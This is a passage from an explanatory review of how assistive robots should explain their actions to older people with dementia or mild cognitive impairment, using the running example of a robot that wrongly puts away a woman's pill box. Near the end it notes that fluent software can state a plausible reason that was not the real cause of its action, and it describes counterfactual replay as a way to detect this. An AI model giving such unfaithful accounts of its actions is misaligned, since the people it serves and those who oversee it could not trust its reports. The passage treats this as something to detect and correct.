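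Six of the eight people later joined one of two focus groups. The first group favoured longer explanations, because a robot that talks about its work provides company. The second wanted explanations to be as short as possible, or preferably no explanations at all, even after a failure. Some participants had changed their minds. The one who had felt overwhelmed at home now said they had liked the talking. The one who had wanted to hear about the obstacle now said that waiting five minutes for an explanation would make some people very nervous.

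Love and colleagues conclude that people form these preferences as they use a robot and reflect on it, rather than arriving with them. That seems plausible, although in a group of three some people may have gone along with the others. The robot's speed mattered too. One participant nearly grabbed the mug while the robot was still on its way, and in both groups the people who wanted brief explanations tended to see the robot as slow and clumsy. People might be more patient with a faster robot.

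The robot also made most of its remarks without being asked. One participant complained that it said "I'm going to get a glass" when it should just have gone to get the glass. Someone who finds that tiresome may still want a proper answer when they ask a question. The study therefore gives makers a good reason to cut announcements, but a weaker reason to shorten answers to users' questions.

The 2025 review *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that continuous feedback worked better than occasional feedback, and favours combining speech with visuals. But the research it covers includes rehabilitation and physical support, in which the person and the robot are doing something together. Someone waiting in an armchair for a cup probably doesn't need to know what the robot is doing at each moment, as someone halfway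 through an exercise does.

### "Based on what?"

The best evidence from people with memory problems comes from Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*. They interviewed 23 people aged 65 to 78 from 12 households. Twelve had mild cognitive impairment (MCI), and the other 11 were partners who lived with them, although a Georgia Tech article (2026) describes the participants as living alone.

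The participants in this study looked at storyboards and did not use a real robot. In the storyboards, a robot called Rosey gave a reminder or raised an alarm and then explained why. Each household chose one everyday scenario and one emergency, and for each a researcher read out four explanations that drew on different information. The table summarizes two of these sets of explanations and adds what a similar answer might be for Ms Hall.

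| Basis of the answer | Reminder to stretch | Smoke in the kitchen | Ms Hall's tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversation | You told me yesterday that you were sore | You told me last week that you forgot to turn off the stove | You asked me to put the box away after each dose |
| Sensor readings | Your watch shows that you have sat for over an hour | The smoke detector went off and the kitchen is hotter than normal | The lid opened at 8.05 |
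| Inferred activity | You haven't moved around all morning | You left the kitchen while your food was cooking | You sat down with the box at breakfast, so I thought you had taken them |
| Confidence score | I'm about 85% confident that this is a good time | I'm about 95% confident that I detected smoke | I'm 90% confident that you took them |

The participants then rated how useful they found each explanation. Explanations based on past conversations got the largest share of positive ratings for everyday reminders, while those based on sensor readings did so for emergencies. Confidence scores came last in both cases. Because there were so few participants, the researchers treat the ratings as a rough guide to the interviews and draw no statistical conclusions from them.

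In the interviews, people said they liked a reminder that drew on something they had told Rosey, because it seemed caring and showed the robot remembered them. They did not want the same manner in an emergency. One man with MCI said he would be "pretty mad" if Rosey was too sweet to him when his kitchen might be on fire. Another participant, whose husband had once left the stove on, thought repeated and overly polite warnings might make him feel worse about his memory.

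Sensor readings reassured people, who could connect them with something real, but the readings also raised doubts. A man with MCI pointed out that his watch often went wrong when he sweated. He asked whether Rosey would know when she was wrong, and what she would do then. His household suggested that she mention the watch's earlier problems and ask whether he felt all right. Ms Hall's family could likewise ask whether the robot would know when the lid sensor was wrong, and what it would do then.

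One participant had a different complaint about confidence scores, saying she would want to know "based on what" if Rosey claimed to be 92% confident. Mathur told Georgia Tech that younger people like to see numbers in explanations and tend to rely on them too much, while numbers reduce older adults' trust. This study cannot confirm that difference because no younger people took part.

It also doesn't show that older people dislike numbers as such, because no explanation combined a confidence score with evidence. Nobody compared "the smoke detector went off" with the same sentence plus a percentage. One man with mild cognitive impairment said he was happy with numbers about something objective, such as whether he had taken his pill, though he would want more than a number. Another suggested grouping the percentages into ranges such as "very high confidence", which is one of several ways to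 express doubt without an exact figure.

Participants also didn't want all the information at once. They imagined Rosey giving a short reason, pausing, and saying more if they asked. A man with MCI said you can always ask for more, but you don't want Rosey to assume you want everything every time. For Ms Hall, the robot could first reply, "I thought you had taken them", and mention the lid if she asked why it thought so.

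This arrangement would also suit Love and colleagues' participants, who wanted brevity most of the time and detail when something went wrong. But it relies on the user asking a second question. If Ms Hall loses track of the conversation after the first reply, she will never hear about the lid. The robot should therefore put everything she needs to spot the mistake in its first reply, then pause before details she can do without, such as the exact time.

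Several people wanted relatives to see the explanations too. One wife imagined a quiet summary of her husband's day, so that she wouldn't have to hover over him. Another participant thought her daughter would want to know if her parents had stopped eating lunch. All but one of these people had their partner beside them during the interview, which can make it awkward to ask for privacy. Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues suggest letting older people decide which explanations to share, with whom and in how much detail. Ms Hall might want her son to know about a missed dose but not about every time she opens the box.

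The researchers saw no strong differences in preference that they could attribute to MCI, but they had not designed the study to find any. They had also selected people who were comfortable reading storyboards, which excluded anyone whose dementia makes it hard to follow a story in pictures. Those people may want something quite different from a robot.

### The same facts in a warmer voice

In interviews, it is hard to separate people's reactions to tone from their reactions to everything else. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, isolated the effect of tone in an experiment with 140 people in the United States, recruited online, with a mean age of 66. A voice assistant called Robin gave reminders and alerts to Arthur, a fictional older man who lived alone, and explained each one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a warm, blunt, lively or reserved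 version of Robin.

All four versions cited the same facts. When Robin reminded Arthur to take out the rubbish, each one could mention that a sensor had detected movement in the kitchen and that the bin was full. The warm version added that a reminder while he was nearby might be helpful, while the blunt version told him to take the rubbish out now. One synthetic voice spoke every line in a neutral tone, so only the wording differed.

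The warm version scored higher than the blunt one on six of seven measures, including trust, reliance and satisfaction with the explanations. For trust, the rank-biserial correlation was 0.33, which means that a random person who heard the warm version would give a higher rating than a random person who heard the blunt one about two times in three. The effects on reliance and satisfaction were slightly smaller. Participants did not find the warm Robin more intelligent. The lively and reserved versions did not differ overall.

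However, the experiment had no neutral version, so participants may have disliked the rudeness more than they liked the warmth. Several who heard the blunt Robin called it "rude", "condescending" or "nagging". A plain, civil sentence might work as well as a warm one.

Each participant also heard explanations based on past conversations and explanations based on sensors. In emergencies, the sensor-based explanations raised trust by 0.25 points, reliance by 0.36 and satisfaction by 0.39 on five-point scales. These gains are modest, but they support the preference for sensor evidence in emergencies that people had expressed in the storyboard interviews. People had also preferred explanations based on past conversations for everyday reminders, but in the experiment the type of explanation made no detectable difference for those reminders.

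The two studies also seem to disagree about warmth. People in the interviews wanted Rosey to be direct in an emergency, but in the experiment the warm Robin's advantage was about the same for alarms as for reminders. This may be because the interviewees were objecting to chatter during a fire, whereas the experiment compared considerate sentences with rude ones, and a message can be both brief and considerate.

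The reserved version's results give some support to this reading. Its trust ratings were 0.31 points higher when it cited sensors than when it cited past conversations, while the lively version's ratings hardly changed. A matter-of-fact manner seems to work best when the robot has a concrete fact to report.

Most participants had used voice assistants, and all were comfortable enough online to take part in paid research. They judged explanations meant for Arthur and did not have to decide whether to get up and check a real stove.

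### Surprise and shared decisions

Older people's answers about length don't settle which facts a short reply should include. The clearest figures on this come from much younger people. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 students and academics, 70% of whom were aged 25 to 34. A belief-desire-intention robot chooses its plans from explicit goals and beliefs about the world, so its reasons are relatively easy to retrieve. In one example, a user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, without the cups, because the door is closed.

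The more an action surprised people, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.3, which would raise a 50% chance of wanting an explanation to about 77%.

Participants also rated the usefulness of six types of explanation from 1 to 5. Those that gave the key facts behind the action averaged 4.38. Adding an unnecessary step lowered the score to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that only gave the overall goal averaged 1.59, barely better than those that just named the action. By this standard, Ms Hall would find "the lid opened, so I thought you had taken them" much more useful than "I want to keep you safe from a double dose".

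Wang and colleagues used these results to design a robot that decides for itself when to explain. It keeps a list of the actions a user expects to follow one another. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and adds it, so that it does not repeat the explanation. This suits a user who remembers the explanation, but Ms Hall might be just as surprised on the tenth morning as on the first, and by then the robot would class the removal of her pill box as something she expects. Answering on demand avoids this problem, because her question is a sign that she doesn't understand what happened.

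Older people differ in whether they want an AI system explained to them. *What should AI explain to you?* (van Leersum, 2026) reports interviews with 28 older adults about what they knew about AI and how they valued explanations of it. In some views explanation was undesirable, in others it was necessary, and in others collaboration mattered most. Most participants thought some form of joint decision-making was important. An earlier conference abstract on the research, *Ageing with AI imaginaries of explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), adds that participants knew little about AI and sometimes saw no value in learning about the inside of a system.

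Joint decision-making resembles what participants in Love and colleagues' study wanted when they offered to tell the robot where to look. In Ms Hall's case, the robot might ask "Have you had your tablets?" before it touches the box. She may not remember correctly, so her answer could not establish whether she had taken them.

### When the robot touches someone

A person cannot easily step back and ask for reasons when a robot is already holding their arm. Researchers know least about what older people want to hear in this situation. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a study of a humanoid that guides older people as they walk, notes that most research on physical contact with robots has involved general adult populations. The study compares older people's acceptance, trust and stress under different kinds of touch. Those measures can show whether someone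 is comfortable, but not whether they know why the robot is steering them.

Some evidence suggests that the reason a robot gives for touching someone strongly affects how they respond. *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (2022) describes research by Chen and colleagues in which people responded better when a robot in a nursing role touched them to clean their skin than when it did so to comfort them. In the original 2011 experiment, the robot wiped the person's forearm with the same movement each time, and only its stated purpose differed. The experiment was not specifically about older people.

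This is compatible with the low scores that Wang and colleagues found for explanations of a goal, because the user in their kitchen scenario had given the order and already knew the goal, so hearing it again didn't help. Someone who feels a robot's hand on their arm may not know why it is there. An answer is useful when it tells the person what they don't already know, which might be the purpose in one case and the evidence in another.

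It is less clear that a robot should announce each touch aloud. People in the 2011 experiment unexpectedly tended to respond more favourably when the robot gave no spoken warning. *Mirror Skin* (2025) notes that spoken cues may not always be effective on their own and proposes a mirror-like display on the robot's skin to show when it intends to touch someone. Even if people prefer touch without a spoken warning, a frail person about to stand up may need one to brace themselves.

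### Who is asked, and when

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from whom the researchers asked. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards about household AI agents to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, nine who said they had memory problems, and nine family carers. Most were on low incomes. The storyboards were about which kinds of help people would accept, and in one scene a bot locks the front door to stop a man with memory loss from wandering off.

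Many of the healthy participants resisted having an agent now, and some feared that accepting one would make dementia more likely. Those with memory problems were more willing, and many wanted the agent to tell them and their carers about a decline they might not notice themselves. A 69-year-old man said that if he began making frequent mistakes with money, his children needed to know. Only one of the nine people with memory problems had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, so even this group may differ from people with dementia.

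A 71-year-old in the healthy group said other people might forget to pay a bill but he didn't, although he had reported memory problems in the study's questionnaire. People like him could easily tell a designer they would never need the robot to explain a missed dose. Their preferences are worth respecting in their own homes but are a poor guide to what Ms Hall needs, and even her own wishes from five years ago might not fit her now.

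It also matters whether people meet a real robot. A rich, friendly explanation on a storyboard takes a few seconds to read, and the reader isn't waiting for the robot to finish a task. In Love and colleagues' study, people sat through a long wait as well as the robot's remarks. That may be why conversation appealed more to people imagining a robot than to people watching one get stuck in a tight space. Storyboards are also weak for studying emergencies, because a calm interviewee has to guess what they would want to hear if they were frightened.

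Novelty can affect what people say about a real robot after a single session. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* (2025), researchers gradually increased people's exposure to the robot in a simulated home, because unfamiliarity or discomfort could affect their attitudes. Preferences may also change with longer use. Mathur, Rahman and Desai cite work by Shahid and colleagues, who found that older adults preferred different voice-assistant personalities in short laboratory sessions than in longer use at home.

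Companionship explains another part of the disagreement. The focus group that liked long explanations valued the company, and may not have wanted more facts about navigation. A robot could chat to a lonely person about the weather or their grandchildren and still answer a question about tablets in two sentences. If designers respond to a wish for company by making explanations longer, they may make the most important fact harder to find.

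It is therefore unwise to fix how a robot talks when it is first set up. Ms Hall may want quiet on a busy morning and conversation in the evening, and her son may not know which she wants. She should be able to say "shorter" or "tell me more" at any time, and whoever looks after her should check now and then that the settings still suit her.

### What people like and what they need

These preferences don't show that an answer would help someone catch a mistake. In the experiment with Robin, the sensor readings were always correct. Mathur, Rahman and Desai acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether people would have relied just as much on outdated or wrong readings.

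In Ms Hall's case, the robot might answer, "The lid sensor shows that you opened the box at 8.05." Older people tend to trust this kind of evidence in urgent situations, but the same reading may have led the robot to a wrong conclusion. A warm delivery would probably make her trust the answer more without making it better supported. Her satisfaction would therefore be a poor test of the answer, since she could be happy with it and still miss her dose.

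A lack of interest in explanations can also mislead designers. When a robot comes back without the cup, the person can see that it has failed, and never learning why does little harm. People who don't want an explanation for that kind of failure may still want to know about a false entry in their medication record, which they can't see. Surprise is also an unreliable sign that someone needs an explanation. If Ms Hall has forgotten about her tablets, the missing box won't surprise her and she won't ask, although she needs the information more than ever.

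It makes sense, then, to let the user decide how loudly the robot speaks, how much it chats, how formal it is, and whether it talks while it works. But whatever her preferences, to judge the robot's action she needs to know what it believed, what it had and had not observed, and what she can do next.

The robot could explain this well enough in two short sentences about the lid and what the camera missed, with an offer to look in the box. That would give the user a cause they can check, which is the sort of explanation people wanted after the robot failed to pick up the orange. It would leave out the route, the percentage and any claim that the robot meant well.

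Some people, like those in the second focus group, will still not want to hear the explanation. Ms Hall is entitled to wave the robot away, and if she does, it can stop talking. Someone still has to look in the box that morning, though, and the explanation should stay in the event log in case she or someone she trusts wants it later.

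## What makes an answer understandable to someone with memory or language loss?

Two short sentences about the lid and the camera would suit most people who want a brief answer from a robot, but Ms Hall may not be able to follow them because dementia can interfere with any of the steps involved. She has to hear the words, keep paying attention until the end, remember the first part while listening to the second, and work out from the grammar who did what. Then she has to connect the explanation to something that happened that morning.

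### The abilities behind one reply

Many people of 81 have some hearing loss. Even healthy older people struggle with fast speech or speech over background noise, as García (2026) notes in *The two faces of elderspeak*, an article on how people talk to older adults. A robot makes noise when it moves, so it should stop before it speaks.

Attention also matters for understanding sentences. Croot, Hodges and Patterson, in *Evidence for impaired sentence comprehension in early Alzheimer's disease*, gave a grammar test to 46 people whose probable Alzheimer's ranged from very mild to moderate. Scores generally fell as the disease progressed and were related to at least one measure of attention. Some people with very mild disease already had trouble, so even someone diagnosed early may not be able to follow a complicated sentence.

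Working memory, which holds words in mind while a person makes sense of them, seems to fail before grammar does. *Sentence comprehension in patients with dementia of the Alzheimer's type* (Liu et al., 2019) tested 22 patients in Beijing and 22 healthy people of similar age. Participants heard sentences such as "The mother who chases the boy is holding an umbrella" and chose the matching picture from four. On the harder type of sentence, healthy people chose correctly 96% of the time, people with mild dementia 84% and people with moderate dementia 73%.

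When the researchers reduced the load on working memory, complex grammar caused problems only for the moderate group. They concluded that people with mild dementia mainly lose track of the words, while people with moderate dementia also have difficulty with the grammar itself. The percentages may not apply to English, which forms such sentences differently. Participants could also listen more than once.

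Ms Hall also needs some memory of the event. This kind of memory is usually lost early in Alzheimer's disease, and many people with mild cognitive impairment have trouble with it even though they understand ordinary sentences well. She may understand "You opened the box" but not know whether it is true.

The table gives a rough guide, since people at the same stage differ widely.

| Ability | MCI | Mild dementia | Moderate to severe dementia |
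|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Depends mainly on the ears | Missed words are harder to guess | She may not mention that she missed something |
| Attention | Slips when two things happen at once | Drifts during a long reply | May last only a few words |
| Working memory | Slightly reduced | The start of a long sentence fades before the end | Holds about one idea at a time |
| Grammar | Usually intact | Mostly intact, but nested clauses overload memory | Impaired in itself |
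| Recall of the event | Patchy | Often gone within minutes | Usually gone |

Most of the research concerns Alzheimer's disease, but other dementias follow different patterns. In Lewy body dementia, attention can change from hour to hour. In semantic dementia, people lose the meanings of words but often remember recent events fairly well, so they are more likely to have trouble understanding the robot's words than remembering what it did.

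### Grammar, speed and repetition

Relatives and care staff are often told to use simple sentences, speak slowly and repeat themselves word for word. Small, Kemper and Lyons (1997), in *Sentence Comprehension in Alzheimer's Disease*, tested this advice with 15 people who had mild to moderate Alzheimer's and 20 healthy older people. Slow speech did not help the patients, but hearing a sentence again did, whether the speaker repeated it exactly or paraphrased it.

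Slowed speech can sound unnatural, particularly when researchers insert a gap after every word. *Effect of speech rate and complexity on sentence comprehension in Alzheimer's disease* (2023) describes an experiment that avoided this problem. A woman recorded each sentence at 180 words a minute and again at 110, adding natural pauses only between phrases or clauses. Fourteen people with Alzheimer's, 12 of them at the mild stage, heard each recording once and pointed to one of four pictures.

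| Type of sentence | Example | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The child across from the mother served the father | 6.8 |
| Passive | The child was served by the father | 7.1 |
| Clause inside a clause | The mother who the child bumped into served the father | 4.8 |

Guessing would have scored 2.5. The researchers had lengthened the active sentences with an extra phrase to match the nested ones, so the lower score for nested sentences is due to their structure, not their length. The pauses made no difference for any type of sentence. Extra time to think may help, but the listener also has to remember the words for longer, and the two effects could cancel out.

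Fourteen people is a small group, and nobody formally tested their hearing. However, several earlier studies also found no benefit from slow speech. García hypothesizes that people with dementia may need both slower speech and easier words, but these experiments give little support for slower speech. A robot should therefore talk to Ms Hall at an ordinary pace, in sentences without clauses inside them, and be ready to repeat them.

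Participants got nearly three in ten of the passive sentences wrong, about the same proportion as for the longer active sentences. Even if Ms Hall understood "The box was moved", she wouldn't learn from it who moved the box.

These tests also differ from a real conversation. Ms Hall can see the empty place on the table where her box was, which should help her. But she is upset, which the test participants had no reason to be.

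### What helps and what only patronises

People often speak differently to someone who looks old. They slow down, raise their pitch, shorten their sentences, call the person "dear" and say "we" when they mean "you". Researchers call this elderspeak, and some parts of it work better than others.

In experiments published in *Psychology and Aging* in 1999, Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden tested which changes in speech helped healthy older adults follow spoken directions on a map. Listeners did better when the speaker added explanatory detail and used fewer subordinate and embedded clauses. Shorter sentences, slower speech and a higher pitch did not improve their performance, and led them to report more trouble understanding.

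Kemper also helped write the University of Kansas' *Elderspeak*, a guide for the public that splits one complicated sentence into simple ones. The original sentence describes a late lunch that upset the speaker's stomach and made her miss a class she enjoys. The new version has three sentences and 21 words, only two fewer than the original, so almost all the improvement comes from the structure. But it no longer states that the lunch caused the upset stomach, so the listener has to infer the connection. This matters little in a story about lunch, but an answer to "why" depends on that connection.

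Elderspeak can also offend people. Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023), in *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful*, played 31 older adults recordings of hospital staff talking to patients with dementia. On a five-point scale of how patronising the speech sounded, neutral speech averaged 1.7, while speech with features of elderspeak scored between 2.1 and 2.9. Ten of the 11 features, including pet names and tag questions such as "aren't we?", made speech sound significantly more patronising. The listeners were judging speech addressed to someone else, and people with dementia might react differently.

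*Elderspeak Communication* (Williams, Herman and colleagues, 2009) reports that, in recordings of care, nursing-home residents with dementia had a 55% probability of resisting care after staff used elderspeak and 26% after ordinary adult speech. HealthDay's report on the same research puts the probability at 36% when staff said nothing. If the same held for robots, Ms Hall could be more likely to resist a robot that took her box away in silence than one that spoke to her normally.

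Part of this link may arise because staff use elderspeak with residents who are already resisting. *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017) reports stronger evidence from a trial that randomly assigned 13 nursing homes to receive staff training or not. Elderspeak fell by 13.6 percentage points from an initial 34.6%, and resistance by 15.3 points from 35.7%. Most of the improvement remained three months later. The training predicted the fall in elderspeak, which predicted the fall in resistance. Only the training was randomly assigned, so it is less certain that the fall in elderspeak caused the fall in resistance.

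Distress can also have a simpler cause, such as pain. *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia* (Shaw, Ward and colleagues, 2021) analysed 88 care encounters. A 15-point reduction in elderspeak was associated with 62% lower odds that the patient rejected care, and a one-point drop in pain with 63% lower odds. If Ms Hall pushes the robot away, her hip may be hurting.

Scholars still disagree about how far elderspeak helps people understand. Shaw, Gordon and Williams (2020), in *Understanding Elderspeak*, reviewed 83 articles and found conflicting results, partly because researchers had defined the term differently. García argues that the combination of features matters most. Simple grammar comes across as help when the voice is neutral, but suggests that the listener is incompetent when the voice is sing-song. García adds that in severe dementia, an exaggerated tone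 or a direct instruction may help hold someone's attention.

None of these studies used a robot's voice. Still, the features that help people understand are mostly grammatical, while those that annoy them are mostly tone and forms of address, so a maker can use the helpful features without the annoying ones.

### Pictures, objects and saying it back

Pictures stay in view after the speaker has finished, which ought to help someone with a weak working memory. Talking Mats is a set of picture symbols that a person arranges under a visual scale to show what they think about a topic. *Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences*, a review of research methods for moderate-to-severe dementia, includes a comparison of Talking Mats with ordinary conversation. People at both the moderate and late stages understood more and stayed on topic better with the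 mats, although the conversations took longer.

The first randomised trial, *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia* (Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson, 2026), was less encouraging. It assigned 101 people receiving home care in Sweden to plan their care with the mats or in the usual way. Those who used the mats felt no more involved or satisfied. A benefit may have been hard to detect because both groups scored near the top of the involvement scale and the same staff ran both kinds of conversation. The trial measured how involved people felt rather than how well they understood, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that people understood more with the mats.

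Talking Mats mainly helps people express their own views, so real objects may be better for helping them follow a robot's account of what it did. In *Methods and approaches for enhancing communication with people with moderate-to-severe dementia*, people experienced in conversations with this group recommended pictures, photographs and objects for getting someone talking. Ms Hall's robot can use the pill box, which is ideal because it shows whether the tablets are still there.

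A picture on a tablet helps only if the person can get to it on the screen. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a talking robot with a tablet in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week to lead memory and conversation exercises. One woman could not swipe to unlock the screen.

Health workers often use teach-back, asking a patient to restate a message in their own words, to check understanding. In a 2015 randomised trial by Griffey and colleagues, emergency patients with limited health literacy understood their discharge instructions better when staff used teach-back. These patients had not been chosen for memory loss. Dementia complicates the method because restating a message requires finding words and remembering the exchange, so Ms Hall could understand the robot and still be unable to repeat its explanation in her own words.

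Teach-back can also feel like an exam. When Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) tested an earlier version of the robot described in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, an 80-year-old woman told them that "nobody takes into account the person that has no memory". Makers can borrow a gentler form of teach-back from the picture experiments, in which people showed what they understood by pointing. If the robot offers to look in the box and Ms Hall reaches for the lid, she has probably understood enough. Researchers can also use teach-back to measure understanding when they test a robot, but in her living room it should be an ordinary part of the conversation.

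### When the robot mishears

A clear answer doesn't help if the robot misunderstood the question. In the 2025 test, three dementia professionals and five people with mild to moderate dementia each talked to the robot for about 20 minutes. Its speech recognition failed on 4% to 37% of the professionals' replies, and on 44% to 100% of replies from the four people with dementia whose results Akinrintoyo and Salomons could report.

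People with dementia often spoke quietly, mumbled or paused to think, and the system treated a pause as the end of their turn. It understood nothing one 87-year-old man said, and it often talked over him. If Ms Hall says, "I had them... no, I didn't," a robot that stops listening at the pause would register only "I had them," which confirms the false record.

Some speech recognition software also removes signs of hesitation. According to *WhisperD* (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025), OpenAI's widely used Whisper system performs less well on impaired speech and mostly leaves out fillers such as "um". A robot could therefore receive "Um... I think so" as "I think so", without the hesitation that should have made it check. WhisperD is a version of Whisper retrained on the speech of people with dementia, including their fillers.

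The robots in the 2026 home trial used WhisperD, but the trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the retraining helped. Participants completed 31 sessions, about half of those planned. One woman lost interest because the robot was slow to respond, and some British participants found its American accent off-putting. Four people completed all their sessions with a relative or other carer present, and a 98-year-old man whose children visited only occasionally completed none. If a robot needs a relative to operate it, it cannot answer Ms Hall while she is alone.

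Waiting through the user's pauses will make the robot even slower. A small sign that it is listening, such as a light or a nod, might make the wait easier.

The robot could also display the words it has heard, so that the user can spot mistakes. For *Should robots display what they hear?*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) tracked the gaze of 44 visitors to a Paris science museum as they talked to a Pepper robot. Half of them saw a transcript of their own words on its chest. When people in this group looked at the robot in the three seconds after speaking, they spent 61% of that time looking at the transcript area. The paper also describes visitors who accepted a reply or gesture until they read the transcript, then decided that the robot had got it wrong.

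The visitors had no stated memory problems and were only chatting. For someone with limited attention, a display that draws the eye to trivial errors probably distracts more than it helps. Displaying the robot's own words can help, however. The man whom the 2025 robot could not understand kept reading its questions on the tablet because he had trouble following them by ear.

When Ms Hall's reply is about her tablets, the robot can repeat the important part aloud: "You haven't had your tablets. Is that right?" She can then correct it without reading anything. The robot should do this only for replies that affect what happens next, because someone who has to confirm every remark will soon stop talking to it.

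### The same question ten minutes later

Ms Hall may ask about her tablets at 8.10, 8.20 and 8.25. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 family carers and dementia professionals for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*. They found that carers often recognise confusion from repeated questions, and that telling the person the time or the situation may help only briefly. One relative described someone who looked at a clock designed for people with dementia and then forgot what it had shown. Family carers also said the constant repetition wore them down.

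A robot has an advantage in answering repeated questions because it does not get tired. One of the professionals interviewed for the 2025 study said that a robot would not roll its eyes at someone who repeats themselves. It should also avoid saying "As I told you". That would be true, but Ms Hall would learn only that she has forgotten.

Consistency is harder to guarantee. A language model that writes a new reply each time might tell Ms Hall about the lid at 8.10 and her son's schedule at 8.20. Even if she has forgotten the first answer, a visitor may hear both and wonder which is true. One solution is to save the facts of the first answer in the event log and let only the wording vary. Small and colleagues found that paraphrases helped as well as exact repetition, so the robot need not repeat itself word for word.

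The facts in the robot's answer must change when the situation does. Once Ms Hall and the robot have looked in the box and found the tablets still there, "I thought you had taken them" is no longer a complete answer. The robot should tell her what they found and what is happening about the late dose.

The robot also cannot easily tell whether a second "why" means she has forgotten the first answer or wants to know more. It can handle both by repeating the whole short answer and then offering more detail. A written card where the box used to stand might save her from asking, if someone removes it when it is no longer true.

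Repeated questions can also be a warning. Ten of the 14 people interviewed in 2026 wanted the robot to involve a carer in some cases, such as when there was a safety risk or doubt about what was happening. Ms Hall may keep asking because she needs her tablets. If she has asked three times and nobody has looked in the box, the robot should contact someone who can.

### Cutting one answer down

Suppose the robot's first attempt to answer Ms Hall contains everything she might want to know:

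"I put away the box you opened at 8.05 because the record showed a 90% chance that you had taken your dose. The record relies on the lid sensor. The camera did not capture you swallowing any tablets. I can check the compartment or ring your son, who changed the schedule yesterday."

That sentence is 54 words long. The evidence on how to improve it is indirect, because none of these studies tested a robot's explanation of this kind.

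The structure should change first, since nested clauses caused the most trouble in the 2023 experiment:

"The lid sensor detected you opening the box at 8.05. The record showed a 90% chance that you had taken your dose, so I put the box away. The camera did not record you swallowing any tablets. Your son changed the schedule yesterday. I can check the compartment or ring him."

This version keeps every fact but drops "because" and "although", so it no longer gives the reason for moving the box. The next version can restore the links with "so" and "but". Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with Alzheimer's made fewer errors with sentences joined this way than with relative clauses.

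There are also too many facts. Liu and colleagues describe research by Rochon, Waters and Caplan, who found that patients had more difficulty as the number of separate ideas in a sentence grew. Removing the time, the percentage, the sensor and the schedule gives:

"I put the box away because I thought you had taken your dose. The lid opened, but my camera did not show you swallowing any tablets. I can check the compartment or ring your son."

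Each cut removes something useful. The time would matter if she had opened the box twice. The percentage showed how sure the robot was, although she can still learn from the sentence about the camera that the robot could be wrong. Leaving out her son's change to the schedule is the most serious loss, because that change might explain the mistake. The robot should have it ready for a follow-up question and mention it to anyone the robot rings.

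Some of the words are still awkward. García notes that Alzheimer's disease weakens vocabulary and slows the search for words, so "tablets" is safer than "dose", and "see" is safer than "capture". "I didn't see you take any" is less precise because it leaves out whether the camera had a clear view. An engineer would want that detail, but she can manage without it for now.

Finally, the robot can offer her one thing to do instead of a choice between two, and bring the box to her as it speaks:

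"I thought you had taken your tablets, so I put the box away. The lid opened, but I didn't see you take any. Shall we look in the box?"

This version has 29 words and leaves out the offer to ring her son, which the robot can make once they have looked. The "we" is not elderspeak, because the two of them will look together. Elderspeak such as "Let's have a little look at our tablets, shall we, dear?" would be much more irritating and no easier to understand.

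The shortest answer will not suit everyone. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used AI systems, relying on carers' accounts for 14 of them. Protective features helped people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment. A man with mild cognitive impairment might reasonably want the time, the sensor and the news about the schedule, and the robot should give him all three in sentences he can follow.

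For someone with severe dementia, even 29 words may be too many. The robot might bring the box, open it where she can see and say, "Here are your tablets." That leaves out why the robot took them, so her care partner should get the full explanation. With the box in front of her, she may still be able to show that she wants it left on the table.

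## Can a robot give the real reason for its action?

"I thought you had taken your tablets, so I put the box away" is short enough for Ms Hall to follow, but it also has to be true. Anyone with access to the event log can check whether the robot's record showed at the time that she had taken them. It is harder to check whether that was why the robot put the box away, because software that produces fluent sentences can give a sensible reason for a movement that had a different cause.

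A faithful answer can still contain a mistake. If the robot moved the box because its record wrongly showed the dose as taken, citing that record is faithful and helps Ms Hall find the error.

### Change the reason and watch the action

The most direct way to find out whether a reason is real is to change it and see whether the action changes. An engineer could replay Ms Hall's morning in a simulator with the same lid reading, images and schedule, but the dose record set to "not taken". If the simulated robot leaves the box on the table, the record made the difference, but if it still takes the box, the robot's answer is in doubt.

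If a robot would have acted the same way without the reason it gave, that does not yet disprove the reason, because a real cause can have a backup. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, gives a classic example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown, but her throw is still what broke it. Ko adopts a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that handles such cases by letting an investigator keep the backup as it actually behaved. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the investigator keeps it from hitting and then takes away Suzy's throw. The bottle now survives, which shows that her throw was a cause.

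Ms Hall's son could have created a backup cause without realising it. Suppose his new schedule had the robot clear the box away at 8.30 regardless of the record, but the robot moved it at 8.06 because of the record. In a replay with the record set to "not taken", the robot still clears the box away, but at 8.30. An engineer who checked the table at nine would conclude that the record didn't matter. If the 8.30 instruction is also switched off, the box stays on the table, which shows that the record was the cause that morning. Her son needs to know about both the record and the schedule, because correcting the record alone would not have kept the box on the table.

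How easily anyone can run such a test depends on how the robot makes decisions.

### Planners that look up the reason

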